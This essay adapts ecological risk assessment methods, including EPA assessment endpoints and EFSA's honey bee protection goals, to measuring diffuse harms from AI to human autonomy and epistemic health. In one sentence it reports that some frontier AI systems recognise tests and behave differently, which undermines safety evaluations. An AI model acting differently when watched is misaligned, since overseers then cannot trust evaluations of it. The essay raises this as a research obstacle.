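# Choosing measurable assessment endpoints for diffuse harms from advanced AI

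## What an assessment endpoint is, and why diffuse AI harms lack one

An assessment endpoint is an exact statement of what a risk assessment is meant to protect. It consists of an entity, such as the coho salmon of a particular river, and an attribute of that entity, such as the survival of its young. The term comes from ecological risk assessment, which environmental agencies use to estimate how likely a pesticide, a dam or an invasive species is to harm living systems, and to inform decisions about how to respond.

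Researchers and governments now want comparable estimates of the risks that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses to human autonomy and epistemic health. Human autonomy is people's capacity to form their own judgements and values and to act on them. Epistemic health is how well people and institutions form accurate beliefs, recognise ignorance and correct errors. Nobody can yet estimate either risk the way an ecologist estimates the risk to a salmon run, partly because nobody has settled which entity and which attribute to assess.

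### How an ecological risk assessment works

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ecological risk assessments in regulating pesticides, industrial chemicals and hazardous waste sites. Its *Guidelines for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1998) describe the method at length, and its current public summary, *Ecological Risk Assessment*, keeps the same structure.

Before the assessment starts, the risk manager (the official who will have to decide) and the risk assessors (the scientists) agree on its goals and scope. EPA keeps this discussion separate from the assessment so that politics can influence the goals but not the findings. In the next step, problem formulation, the assessors choose the endpoints, draw up a conceptual model of how a stressor might reach and affect them, and write a plan for the analysis. A stressor is anything that may cause harm, although EPA notes that the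 same stressor can harm one part of an ecosystem and benefit another. A widely used AI system would be a stressor with similarly mixed effects.

In the analysis phase, assessors work out the exposure, which is the contact between the stressor and the thing it may harm, and the effect that a given amount of exposure produces. In risk characterization, they compare the measured or expected exposure with the exposure that does damage, estimate the risk, and explain how sure they are and whether the effect would matter. They can use the procedure to predict what a new dam would do or to find out why a region's amphibians have declined. They often return to the problem formulation because of something they learn in the analysis.

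Everything after problem formulation depends on the endpoint, because without one an assessor does not know whose exposure to measure or which effect to look for. When EPA reviewed its own case studies, it repeatedly found faults such as unclear goals and endpoints too ambiguous to define or measure.

### The coho salmon example

EPA illustrates the vocabulary with coho salmon, a fish that hatches in rivers, matures at sea and returns to fresh water to breed.

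| Term | Meaning | Coho salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Management goal | A broad statement of what people want | A viable, self-sustaining population that supports subsistence and sport fishing |
| Entity (first half of the assessment endpoint) | The thing to protect | Coho salmon |
| Attribute (second half of the assessment endpoint) | The property that matters and may change | Breeding success, survival of fry (young fish), return rates of adults |
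| Measure of effect | What assessors observe or test in order to estimate change in the endpoint | Response of eggs and fry to low oxygen; behaviour of adults at obstacles; egg survival as sediment changes |
| Measure of exposure | How much of the stressor there is, and whether it reaches the entity | Number of dams and how easily fish pass them; toxic chemicals in water and tissue |
| Measure of ecosystem and receptor characteristics | Conditions that alter the exposure or the response (the "receptor" is whatever meets the stressor) | Water temperature and speed; suitable breeding ground; food for fry |

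Fry survival is a quantity, but "viable" is an aspiration, and two competent biologists could disagree about whether the salmon in the same river are viable. EPA wants endpoints to be neutral as well as specific, so an endpoint leaves out words like "protect" and "restore", as well as words like "loss" that presuppose the direction of change. How large a fall people should tolerate is a separate decision.

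The endpoint also differs from the measure. An experimenter who keeps salmon eggs in a tank with little oxygen learns how those eggs respond, and has to infer from that what happens in the river. If the endpoint is the reproductive success of blue jays, an observer can measure it directly by counting eggs and fledglings. But nobody would poison an endangered bird to learn how sensitive it is, so assessors use a surrogate measure, which they take on something other than the endpoint itself.

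EPA credits the older terms to the ecologist Glenn Suter, whose 1989 definition went into the agency's 1992 framework. Suter called the thing one observes a "measurement endpoint", but the term caused confusion, and people began to apply it to measures that had nothing to do with effects. In 1998 EPA replaced it with "measure of effect" and created separate categories for exposure and ecosystem conditions. The distinction matters because a count of chatbot users is not evidence that anyone thinks less clearly, just as a count of dams is not evidence that salmon are dying.

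Ecologists' counterpart to "autonomy" was "integrity". The US Clean Water Act sets the goal of protecting the chemical, physical and biological integrity of the nation's waters. EPA judged "ecological integrity" too vague for an endpoint unless someone defines it for a particular ecosystem, habitat or entity. For chemical pollutants, the agency defined it as the survival, growth and reproduction of fish, aquatic invertebrates and algae. It assesses these with laboratory toxicity tests, including tests of lethal concentrations on at least eight species, and assumes that the tested species represent a natural community. This definition omits some harms, since a river can meet every chemical criterion and still have a dam that blocks salmon. But critics can identify and dispute what the agency left out, which is hard to do with "integrity".

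### Harms with and without an obvious endpoint

Some harms from AI don't need this work because the entity and attribute are already clear. If a fraudster uses AI to empty someone's bank account, the entity is the account holder and the attribute is the money. Death and sexual abuse by deepfake are at least as clear. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites a Unicef figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries who disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit fakes in the past year.

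An obvious endpoint does not guarantee good data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds ample documentation that criminals use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe these crimes are. The difficulty with these crimes is counting them, whereas with a diffuse harm people do not yet know what to count.

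A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people or institutions, usually appears late, and has several causes. Suppose chatbots made a hundred million people slightly worse at spotting a bad argument. No single user could point to an injury, and anyone who noticed a decline could just as well blame schools or phones. Bengio and colleagues add in the safety report that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety where harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source".

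The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten critical gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, and the first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and of risk thresholds. The committee was considering frontier AI in general, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. If Parliament lacks agreed thresholds even for those, it is not surprising that there are none for autonomy.

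### The evidence gaps

The safety report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and had guidance from more than 100 experts, has a section on autonomy. Bengio and colleagues start with a common definition of autonomy, the capacity for self-rule, and divide it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both.

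This account explains the concept adequately, but it does not give us anything as measurable as "fry survival". Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the same section that researchers have no consensus definition of autonomy in human-AI interaction, which makes effects on autonomy hard to observe or evaluate. The studies they cite illustrate the difficulty. In one, clinicians who had worked with AI support for three months became worse at detecting tumours without it, a drop that Bengio and colleagues put at 6%. In another, with 666 participants, heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on a scale of critical-thinking behaviours. Both findings appear under the heading of critical thinking, although the first is about a professional skill that researchers observed and the second relies on self-reports. The second study also leaves open whether using AI reduces critical thinking or people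 who think less critically use AI more. A sceptic could accept both results and still deny that anyone had lost autonomy, since a doctor who finds fewer tumours unaided has lost some skill but may have no less control over their own life.

Another obstacle is that independent researchers see little of how people use chatbots and companion apps, so they depend on what companies release. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that around 0.07% show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Even the smaller rate came to roughly 490,000 people, based on the number of users at the time. These figures do not establish that ChatGPT caused the attachment or the crises. Outsiders do not have the underlying conversations, so they cannot check the rates or look for other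 effects.

Many of these habits are new, so few studies have followed the same users for long. Researchers who see a change therefore often cannot tell whether it is a brief adjustment to a new tool or a lasting shift.

The widest gap is at the level of society. Some researchers argue that people with weaker decision-making skills would oversee AI systems less well in critical sectors, or that individual losses could accumulate across economic and political systems until they cross some threshold. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and report that empirical methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects are lacking. Without such methods, the fact that nobody has observed a society-wide loss of autonomy is only weak evidence against one, though it doesn't suggest that one is under way.

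The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations released in July 2026, includes autonomy among its subjects and warns that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. For a diffuse harm, the problem is worse than delay, because later measurements have no baseline if nobody measured the attribute before the technology spread.

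The Singapore Consensus came out of a May 2026 meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In it, Bengio and colleagues call the downstream consequences of AI "diffuse and systemic" and say current research greatly under-emphasises them. They ask researchers for field tests and studies with human participants, which might start with small controlled trials and expand gradually, as drug trials do. They also ask for analysis of usage data and for forecasts that use structured techniques from fields such as nuclear safety and flight control.

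In one example, posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum showed a sharp rise in talk of attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists first reported it. This is a useful early signal, but people choose whether to post, and talk about dependence can grow faster than dependence itself.

These are mostly requests for methods. The Consensus lists subjects for field tests, such as polarisation, inequality, mental health and education, but these are about as specific as management goals. To test the effect of AI on polarisation, a researcher still has to decide whose opinions to study and which property of those opinions to measure.

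### Where the comparison with ecology holds, and where it fails

Delayed effects, multiple causes and disagreement about what matters seem to put autonomy beyond assessment, but all three are routine in ecology. The temperature at which marine turtle eggs incubate alters the sex ratio of the hatchlings, but the effects on the population appear only years later, when those turtles begin to breed. EPA calls multiple stressors "the norm". It also acknowledges that neither professionals nor the public always agree on which features of an ecosystem are the most valuable.

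EPA's notion of exposure also covers harm caused by the absence of something. The larvae of certain freshwater mussels must spend a month attached to the gills of a particular fish, so the mussels die out where that fish has disappeared, even if managers restore the riverbed. Lost practice might work similarly. The clinicians' skill may have faded because they judged fewer cases alone, even if the AI system never gave them bad advice.

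The first problem with the comparison is that people can report on themselves. For part of what autonomy means, self-reports are almost the only source of evidence. Psychologists who work with Self-Determination Theory, a theory of motivation, stress a sense of ownership over one's actions, which only the person concerned can report. People can also consent to experiments. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort. But self-reports are harder to rely on when the stressor may have altered the judgement behind them. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe in the safety report, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. Many would presumably have said those views were their own if asked.

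People, unlike the salmon in an ecological assessment, also have their own views about what is good for them, and those views differ. One person may feel that handing all her correspondence to an AI assistant makes her less herself, while her neighbour does the same and feels free to do what he cares about. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) calls disagreement over how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", though voting and similar procedures can produce acceptable decisions while the disagreement remains. It also notes that preferences may be malleable or incomplete. Exposure to AI can therefore change the standard by which people judge that exposure, a difficulty with no close parallel in assessing a river.

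People also often behave differently when they know someone is watching. Wild fish react to nets and tags too, but people can change their behaviour in advance if they expect to be measured. For example, some researchers have suggested that organisations run "reliance drills" to find out whether staff rely too heavily on AI. Staff who expect a drill will probably check the system's output more carefully than usual, so the drill will underestimate their overreliance.

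AI is also harder to study as a stressor than a pesticide, which is the same molecule in the laboratory and in the field. Some frontier AI systems can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which has already undermined some safety evaluations. Developers also replace their models quickly, so a study that follows users for two years may describe a product that is no longer in use.

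## Choosing what to protect: entities and attributes

Assessors have to choose an entity and an attribute before they can address problems such as self-conscious test subjects or short-lived AI models. Ecologists start with a goal that is too broad to measure directly and narrow it in steps. EPA illustrates the steps with Waquoit Bay, a small estuary on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, where thick mats of algae had spread, most of the eelgrass had died and the scallops had disappeared.

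### From a goal to an endpoint

The goal for Waquoit Bay was to restore water quality and habitat so that the bay could support diverse, self-sustaining fish and shellfish, and to reverse ongoing damage. It came from public meetings, the existing aims of local organisations, and state and federal regulations. The assessors turned it into ten management objectives, all of which had to be met to achieve the goal. They included fewer episodes of low oxygen, viable eelgrass beds, a scallop population large enough for sport fishing, and no bacterial contamination that would close shellfish beds.

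Several of these objectives still contain words like "viable". The assessors arrived at things they could measure only in the last step, when they chose eight entities and their attributes as assessment endpoints. One endpoint was the area and patch size of the eelgrass beds. They chose eelgrass because scallops and young fish depend on it, it is highly sensitive to excess algae, and people who use the bay regard plentiful eelgrass as a sign that the bay is healthy. One well-chosen entity can serve several objectives, which helps explain why ten objectives became eight endpoints.

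The same steps would work in a hospital. Suppose a health ministry wants doctors to keep their independent judgement while hospitals adopt AI that reads scans. Its objectives might be that doctors can still read a scan when the AI is down, that they notice when the AI is wrong, and that new doctors learn to read scans. Candidate entities would include qualified radiologists, trainees and the staff who work at night without a specialist. One possible endpoint is the proportion of tumours that trainees find unaided at the end of their training. This doesn't cover the patient's say in the decision, so the ministry could add a second endpoint for that.

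### Three criteria for choosing

A bay or a hospital contains far more entities and attributes that could be protected than anyone can study. EPA gives assessors three criteria for choosing among them: ecological relevance, susceptibility, and relevance to management goals.

An entity is ecologically relevant if other parts of the system depend on it, for example as food or habitat. Salmon easily qualify in the rivers where they breed, since many animals eat them and they eat large numbers of invertebrates. The entity must also belong, or have once belonged, to the ecosystem in question.

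Susceptibility combines sensitivity with exposure. Sensitivity often depends on the stage of life. Fine sediment, for example, can smother salmon eggs and fry. It also depends on a species' life history, since extra deaths are more likely to wipe out animals that live long and breed slowly. The timing of exposure matters as well as the amount, because a brief exposure during a sensitive period may do more harm than a long one outside it.

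An assessment is more likely to be used if its endpoints are relevant to management goals. Risk managers pay more attention when it covers something people care about, such as a commercial fishery, a wetland that prevents floods, or eagles and whales. EPA considers ecological relevance and susceptibility essential for a scientifically defensible choice, and warns that a choice based only on public perceptions could overlook what is ecologically important. If a critical endpoint is unpopular, the assessor may have to argue for it.

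The assessor can often satisfy both the scientists and the public by choosing a different link in the same causal chain as the endpoint. In EPA's example, someone plans to spray pesticide around a lake to control insects. The pesticide kills midges, which are the base of a food web that supports a native fish popular with anglers. Both are important to the lake, but few people would act to save midges. The assessor therefore makes the fishery the endpoint and studies the midges to predict the effect on the fish, which is something the manager wants to know.

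An assessor of AI could do the same. If local reporters began to rely on chatbots, they might search the archives less often. Few residents would mind that, but they might mind a good deal if they ended up with false beliefs about what the council had decided. The assessor could therefore choose to protect the residents' knowledge, which corresponds to the fishery, rather than the reporters' searches, which correspond to the midges.

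Ecological relevance also translates fairly well to AI. People's skill at long division may be very susceptible to AI, but arguably not much else depends on it. Their ability to notice an AI system's mistakes is a stronger candidate, because all human oversight of AI systems relies on it.

EPA adds a rule: "Data availability alone is not an adequate criterion for selection." The attribute has to be measurable in principle, but the methods and models need not exist yet. Without this rule, assessors would tend to protect whatever earlier scientists had counted. The temptation is strong with AI because companies hold vast records of messages, session lengths and ratings, and psychologists have ready-made questionnaires. These may turn out to be good measures of something, but the existence of a critical-thinking questionnaire is no reason to make people's opinion of their own critical thinking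 the thing to protect. A drawback of the rule is that an assessor may choose an endpoint and then wait years for a method.

When a harm has several causes, it also helps to choose an endpoint that reflects all of them. The National Crop Loss Assessment Network, an American research programme, mainly studied damage from ozone. Because it chose crop yield as its endpoint, it could also account for sulphur dioxide and soil moisture, which affect yield too and whose effects can be measured in the same units. The reading ability of 15-year-olds might similarly capture the effects of chatbots, phones and changes in schooling. EPA particularly recommends endpoints that respond to many stressors but respond differently to each, so that assessors can tell the effects apart. Reading ability might well not respond differently enough to each cause for assessors to do this.

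### Common errors

EPA lists eight problems that come up when assessors choose endpoints. The table sets its ecological examples beside hypothetical counterparts for AI.

| Error | Ecological example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint is really a goal | Maintain and restore endemic populations | Preserve human autonomy |
| The endpoint is vague | "Estuarine integrity" instead of eelgrass abundance and distribution | "A healthy information environment" instead of the accuracy of adults' beliefs about a vaccine's side effects |
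| The entity would be better as a measure | Emergence of midges, which helps to assess how fish feed | Clicks on the sources under a chatbot's answer, which help to assess whether users check claims |
| The entity is not very sensitive to the stressor | Catfish instead of salmon, for sediment | Adults who learned to write before chatbots existed, instead of pupils who are learning now |
| The entity is not exposed to the stressor | Insect-eating birds, for pesticide on seeds | Primary-school pupils, for a drafting tool that only law firms use |
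| The entity is irrelevant to the assessment | Lake fish in a salmon stream | University students, when the question is whether nurses still challenge a system's advice |
| The assessors overlook the importance of a species or attribute | The host fish that mussel larvae need | The routine drafting through which junior lawyers learn to judge a contract |
| The attribute is not sensitive enough | Survival instead of recruitment (the arrival of new young) in an endangered species | Accuracy of diagnoses made with AI, instead of accuracy without it |

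Lack of exposure to AI is harder to establish than it appears in the table. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still read articles that a chatbot wrote, or take advice from a friend who consulted one. EPA counts indirect exposure, so an assessor should check before treating non-users as unexposed.

Choosing an attribute that is insensitive to the harm may be the most dangerous error, because the measurements can improve while the harm grows. If an AI system improves, the diagnoses that doctors make with its help will probably improve too, even while the doctors become worse at working alone. A hospital that tracks only the assisted diagnoses won't notice this decline until the system fails or meets a kind of case it cannot handle.

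EPA describes a related mistake in assessing a new dam on a salmon stream. A game fish that grows well in reservoirs and is popular with local anglers would meet a goal of "fishable" waters, but it is the wrong entity for this assessment because the dam creates the conditions in which it thrives. EPA suggests "reproducing populations of indigenous salmonids" (native fish of the salmon family) instead. How quickly people can get an answer to a question is a poor choice for assessing AI for the same reason. Chatbots will almost always improve that speed, and the improvement is real, but it doesn't measure what happened to the abilities people used before.

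### Generic endpoints and the laws behind them

If every team of assessors chooses endpoints from scratch, the work is slow and the results are hard to compare. After the 1998 guidelines came out, EPA surveyed its assessors, who ranked further guidance on endpoints among their highest priorities. In response, EPA published *Generic Ecological Assessment Endpoints (GEAEs) for Ecological Risk Assessment* (2003), a list of ready-made entities and attributes that assessors can adapt to each case. Glenn Suter, whose definitions had shaped the earlier framework, chaired the panel that wrote it.

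The panel required a generic endpoint to be useful in the agency's decisions, practical and well defined. It judged usefulness from statutes, treaties, regulations, court rulings and the agency's own past actions. An endpoint was practical if methods for estimating the risk already existed. It was well defined if it had an entity and an attribute that the public could understand and scientists would not find ambiguous.

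The second edition, EPA's *Generic Ecological Assessment Endpoints (GEAEs) For Ecological Risk Assessment* (2016), kept the original 15 endpoints. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Entity | Attributes | Examples of precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Organisms within the population or community under assessment | Kills; gross anomalies; survival, fecundity and growth | Vertebrates, shellfish, endangered species |
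| Populations | Members of one species in a defined area | Extirpation (local loss); abundance; production | Game fish, harvested plants |
| Communities and ecosystems | Several species in a defined area, with or without their physical surroundings | Number of species or other taxa; abundance; production; area; function; physical structure | Coral reefs, wetlands |
| Officially designated places | Critical habitat of threatened species; special places such as parks | Habitat area; habitat quality; the properties that earned a place its status | National parks, the Great Lakes |

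Some of these overlap. A fish kill reduces the abundance of fish, and extirpation reduces it to zero. EPA treats them separately because they call for different evidence and have different consequences. Dead fish on a riverbank are easy to see, but showing that a population has fallen by a fifth takes long and careful counting. A fishery loses some income when its catch shrinks and closes when the fish are extirpated.

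A companion table lists the policy support and available methods for each endpoint. For kills, the support includes the agency's restrictions on the pesticides diazinon and carbofuran after repeated bird deaths, and the methods include toxicity tests and reports of dead animals. Other entries are weaker. For example, the law protects wetland functions, such as storing water and retaining nutrients, but assessors generally cannot observe or predict a loss of function unless the wetland also shrinks.

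The statutes were too imprecise to produce this list on their own. The Clean Water Act, for example, refers to "a balanced indigenous population of fish, shellfish and invertebrates", but in biology a population has only one species. EPA therefore relied mainly on precedent to interpret such phrases. The precedents include federal court rulings that upheld action to prevent kills even where there was no effect on a population or community, so an assessor who chooses bird kills as an endpoint does not have to prove that the species is in decline.

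A generic endpoint still needs a place, a time and a boundary. EPA shows how "kills of organisms" might become the episodic death of at least 10 fish, of any species, in the kilometre of river below a waste pipe. Setting the boundary is partly a matter of judgement. The belted kingfisher, a fish-eating bird, lives across nearly all of North America, so an assessor who took the whole species as the entity would lose any local effect in the average. Twenty metres of stream, however, may not feed a single pair, and nobody would act on a change there. EPA suggests using the kingfishers of a watershed or a lake, and insists that assessors fix the scale at the start and not adjust it later to get the result they want. Assessors would face the same temptation with AI, because an effect on first-year medical students could look alarming among the students of one hospital and vanish in an average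 over all adults.

The requirement that methods already exist seems to contradict the rule against choosing endpoints because data on them are available. EPA reconciles the two by letting assessors use novel endpoints in individual cases. It also lists candidates that had not yet fully met the criteria, including courtship behaviour, genetic diversity and ecosystem resilience. Even so, a list of endpoints chosen under this requirement favours attributes that scientists could already measure when it was written.

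Lists of endpoints also go out of date, and an unrevised list would do so much faster for AI than it did for rivers. The 2003 panel recommended a continual, open process for revising the endpoints and a way to track the precedents behind the agency's decisions. EPA reports that neither recommendation was carried out. EPA (2010) records that more than 50 of the agency's scientists met to review its practice and found that different parts of the agency applied the general guidance very unevenly.

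Anyone who drew up such a list for AI would need similar support, and European Union law has some usable wording. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses to distort consumers' behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems in similar terms. The consumer could be the entity, and the ability to make an informed decision could be the attribute. But these laws prohibit conduct, whereas the Clean Water Act sets a goal for the condition of the water. If a chatbot made its users worse at weighing evidence without manipulating anyone, neither law would clearly apply.

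Professional regulation may offer better precedents for protecting skill. Authorities already test whether pilots and doctors are competent, so the law recognises skill and methods for measuring it exist. There is much less precedent for protecting the accuracy of public beliefs. Democracies rarely legislate on how well informed their citizens should be, and with good reason, because a government with the power to judge that could easily abuse it. An endpoint of this kind might have to rest on narrower duties, such as election authorities' duty to inform voters.

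### Ecosystem services and their paradoxes

An endpoint can have legal support and still fail to persuade decision makers. If they learn that a project threatens mayflies, they may ask what mayflies are good for. To help assessors answer, the 2016 edition added a second list of endpoints based on ecosystem services. These services are what a functioning ecosystem contributes to human well-being, now or potentially in the future, including food, clean water, flood control, pollination and pleasant scenery. The new endpoints also consist of an entity and an attribute, but the attribute is a benefit to people, such as a forest's production of timber.

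In an assessment of acid-forming air pollution, for example, the conventional endpoint was the growth of red spruce and sugar maple. From that, the assessors could derive services such as maple syrup, carbon storage and autumn colours. They described several services but concentrated on timber because they could quantify and price it, so their choice again depended partly on convenience.

EPA warns that measuring ecosystem services can lead to strange conclusions. In one case, a trout population provided no services as long as anglers took no fish. It provided more if someone built a road and a car park, and more still if anglers ate their catch instead of releasing it. The Maurepas Swamp in Louisiana provided $215,000 a year in water treatment while it received untreated effluent. When the effluent stopped, the value of that service fell to zero.

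Rare species also score badly on services, because a few animals usually do less for people than many. One service can rise as another falls. For example, weedkiller that runs into a lake may kill algae and clear the water for swimmers but leave anglers with fewer fish. The most useful parts of an ecosystem also don't tend to be the most exposed or the most sensitive. EPA therefore requires conventional endpoints in every ecological risk assessment and treats services as an optional addition.

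Measures of AI usage and satisfaction have the same weakness. Conversations, returning users and favourable ratings measure what a product delivers, and they can rise because people have become less able to manage without it. A woman who still writes her own letters adds nothing to the total, like a trout that nobody catches. A companion app used by lonely people is similar to the swamp, because the comfort it provides grows with the number of lonely people. If they found friends, that comfort would shrink, and an assessor who used it as the endpoint would record their new friendships as a loss.

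An assessment should still consider usage and satisfaction. Pupils may return to an AI tutor because they are learning from it, and leaving out such benefits would make the assessment lopsided. EPA concedes that a conventional assessment would normally omit the clearer water in the lake. But the benefits should be considered alongside an endpoint such as what the pupils can do on their own, and cannot replace it.

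### The vultures that nobody tested

Thinking about services can also reveal an overlooked entity. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures. Farmers left dead cattle in the open, and the birds could strip a cow to the bone in about 40 minutes. In the second half of the 1990s, their numbers fell by over 95%.

The collapse was hard to see at first. In 1996 the ornithologist Vibhu Prakash found only half of the 353 nesting pairs that observers had recorded in 1984 in Keoladeo National Park, south of Delhi. When he told his colleagues, some had noticed the same decline at their own study sites but had blamed local conditions. People suspected a new disease, pesticides, or deliberate poisoning by Western countries.

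Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues (2004), in *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*, traced the decline to diclofenac, a common painkiller. At colonies in Pakistan with more than 2,400 active nests in total, 5% to 86% of adult and subadult birds were dying each year, and the populations had declined by 34% to 95%. The deaths were associated with kidney failure, and the birds with kidney failure carried diclofenac residues. These field observations alone could not settle whether the drug was responsible, so Oaks and colleagues gave it to vultures directly and also fed them meat from treated livestock. Both produced the same disease.

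People had used diclofenac for two decades, and it was harmless to cattle. After a patent expired, Indian companies began to sell cheap versions, so farmers started giving the drug to their animals around 1994. India banned veterinary use in 2006, but illegal use continued and the vultures have not recovered.

People also died, according to *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024). Without vultures, carcasses rotted in fields and rivers and fed dogs and rats, which spread diseases such as rabies. The two economists compared death rates before and after 1994 in districts whose habitat had suited the affected vultures and in districts where it had not. Deaths from all causes rose by an average of 4.7% in the suitable districts relative to the others. That amounts to 104,386 additional deaths a year in a population of 430 million. The economists value this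 loss of life at $69.4 billion a year.

These figures are uncertain. Nobody had counted vultures district by district before the collapse, so Frank and Sudarshan used range maps to infer where the birds had lived. India's civil registers also missed roughly half of all deaths, although this matters less when comparing changes over time. Frank and Sudarshan assume that, without the collapse, death rates in the two groups of districts would have moved in parallel, as they did in the years before 1994. Since the comparison districts probably lost some vultures too, the true effect may be larger.

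An assessor who applied the three criteria in 1993 would have found vultures ecologically relevant, but might not have judged them susceptible, since nobody knew that diclofenac was poisonous to them. Testing a different vulture species might even have reassured the assessor. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026), in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, note that the North American turkey vulture is relatively insensitive to the drug. They add that regulators do not routinely test either vultures or coho salmon, the fish in EPA's own example. A chemical from car tyres kills coho at very low concentrations, while the small fish that laboratories commonly use can tolerate concentrations at least a hundred times higher.

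A better starting point would have been to ask what happens to a treated cow after it dies, and who disposes of it. Vultures were unpopular (Darwin called one "disgusting"), so a survey of public values could easily have missed them. EPA's list of candidate endpoints that had not yet met its criteria includes decomposition rates and "attributes that influence public health", which together nearly describe what India lost.

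Public knowledge may depend on volunteers whom most readers never think about, such as those who correct errors in online encyclopaedias and answer questions on technical forums. If those readers move to chatbots, the volunteers may lose the audience that kept them going, even if they never use AI themselves. An assessor who studied only chatbot users would miss this loss.

Even after a disaster, regulators may not add the missing entity. Spain authorised diclofenac for animals in 2013, nine years after the discovery in Pakistan. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) examined the danger to scavenging birds only after the European Commission asked it to in September 2014, according to EMA's *Diclofenac use in animals poses a risk to European vultures*. EMA's *Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal Products for Veterinary Use* notes that assessing the risk to birds that eat treated carcasses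 "is not a standard environmental risk assessment". The first documented death of a cinereous vulture from the drug followed in 2020, according to *Tracing Veterinary Pharmaceuticals through Regurgitated Pellets*, though Spain has so far avoided a collapse like South Asia's.

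## Setting how much change is tolerable: the honey bee case

An entity and an attribute define what to monitor, but not how much change is acceptable. Most insecticides kill some bees, so a regulator that allowed no bee deaths would have to ban nearly all of them. Someone has to decide how large a loss is acceptable, how long it may last and where it counts. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticide risks for the European Union, calls an endpoint that includes these decisions a specific protection goal. Its work on such a goal for honey bees has produced two limits, 7% in 2013 and 10% in 2021, but in May 2026 regulators were still using a test from 2002.

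### A template with five parts

EFSA's method starts from the ecosystem services that a stressor might impair. For bees, these were pollination, food and genetic resources, and people's cultural attachment to bees. The assessors then identify the organisms that deliver the services, called "service-providing units", which here are honey bees, bumble bees and solitary bees. Finally, they specify under five headings how well to protect each unit. The bee column in this table follows EFSA's *Review of the Guidance Document for the risk assessment for bees* (2020). The last column continues the example of trainee radiologists, whose service is to find tumours when the AI is wrong or unavailable. This column is hypothetical, and its numbers are placeholders.

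| Part | What it settles | Honey bee goal of 2013 | Possible goal for trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | What to protect | The colony | Trainees in hospitals that use AI to read scans |
| Attribute | Which property matters | Number of adult bees | Share of tumours they find without AI |
| Magnitude | The largest tolerable change | Less than 7% below colonies without the pesticide | 5% below trainees who learned without AI |
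| Duration | How long a larger change may last | No time at all | One month after a new system arrives |
| Area | Where the limit applies | The edge of the treated field | Each hospital separately |

Each part also affects the design of a field study, as Ippolito, Focks and colleagues explain in *Analysis of background variability of honey bee colony size* (2021). In such a study, experimenters compare hives beside a treated crop with hives beside an untreated one. The attribute is the main thing they count, and the magnitude determines how many hives they need. The duration affects how often they open the hives and how long the study lasts. Under the 2013 guidance, it should last at least 42 days, which is two cycles of raising young.

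An assessor can set the duration in two ways. EFSA's threshold option never allows the loss to exceed the limit, while its recovery option allows this temporarily if the colony recovers by a deadline. One candidate deadline for honey bees was 21 days, the time it takes to raise a new generation of workers. But if those 21 days fall while the crop is flowering, the farmer still loses the pollination even though the colony recovers. Similarly, a dip in trainees' unaided skill might be harmless in the first month of a new system but serious in the month before they start working alone at night.

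The area matters because a local loss may not show up in an average. EFSA chose the edge of the field because colonies there usually get the highest dose, so a limit that protects them also protects colonies farther away. Exposure still varies among colonies at the edge, and the risk managers never decided which level to assume. EFSA proposed the 90th percentile, an exposure higher than nine-tenths of those expected there. For AI, the equivalent would be to assess a system's heaviest users rather than the average citizen, who may barely use it.

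### From "unacceptable effects" to 7%

EU law allows a pesticide on the market only if it has no unacceptable effects on the environment. EFSA's *Bees and pesticides* notes that the law does not define "unacceptable" in numbers. Regulators therefore relied on a scheme from 2002, whose basic test compared the amount of pesticide a farmer applied with the dose that killed half the bees in a laboratory. A chemical could pass that test and still make surviving bees worse at foraging or raising young. The campaign group PAN Europe (2026) adds that the scheme leaves out important routes of exposure and every bee other than the honey bee.

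EFSA published a replacement in 2013 that made colony size the attribute. This brought sublethal harm into the assessment, because a colony shrinks when its foragers get lost or its larvae die. The replacement also required any effect on colony size to be "negligible", which it defined as a loss of less than 7%.

The number came from expert judgement. The experts believed that beekeepers could notice a loss only if it was 7% or more, and they also considered what was then known about how many bees die anyway. The threshold for a "large" loss was better supported. The experts agreed unanimously that a colony that lost over a third of its bees would probably become less viable, pollinate less and yield less honey. The boundaries of "small" and "medium" were spaced evenly between these two values. Ippolito and colleagues concede that the definition of "negligible" was not based on a clear biological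 threshold, and that this made a dispute likely.

The member states never endorsed the guidance in the EU's Standing Committee on Plants, Animals, Food and Feed, so it could not take effect. Some states and stakeholders argued that nobody could run a field study precise enough to detect a 7% loss. To get 200 similar colonies, they said, an experimenter would have to start with 500 and discard the weakest and strongest, and only two or three beekeepers in the member states had that many. The colonies would also stop being similar after six weeks. Honey bees forage over such a large area that the experimenter can't easily keep them away from other farmers' pesticides.

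These are serious objections to the test. They don't show that a colony can lose more than 7% of its bees without harm.

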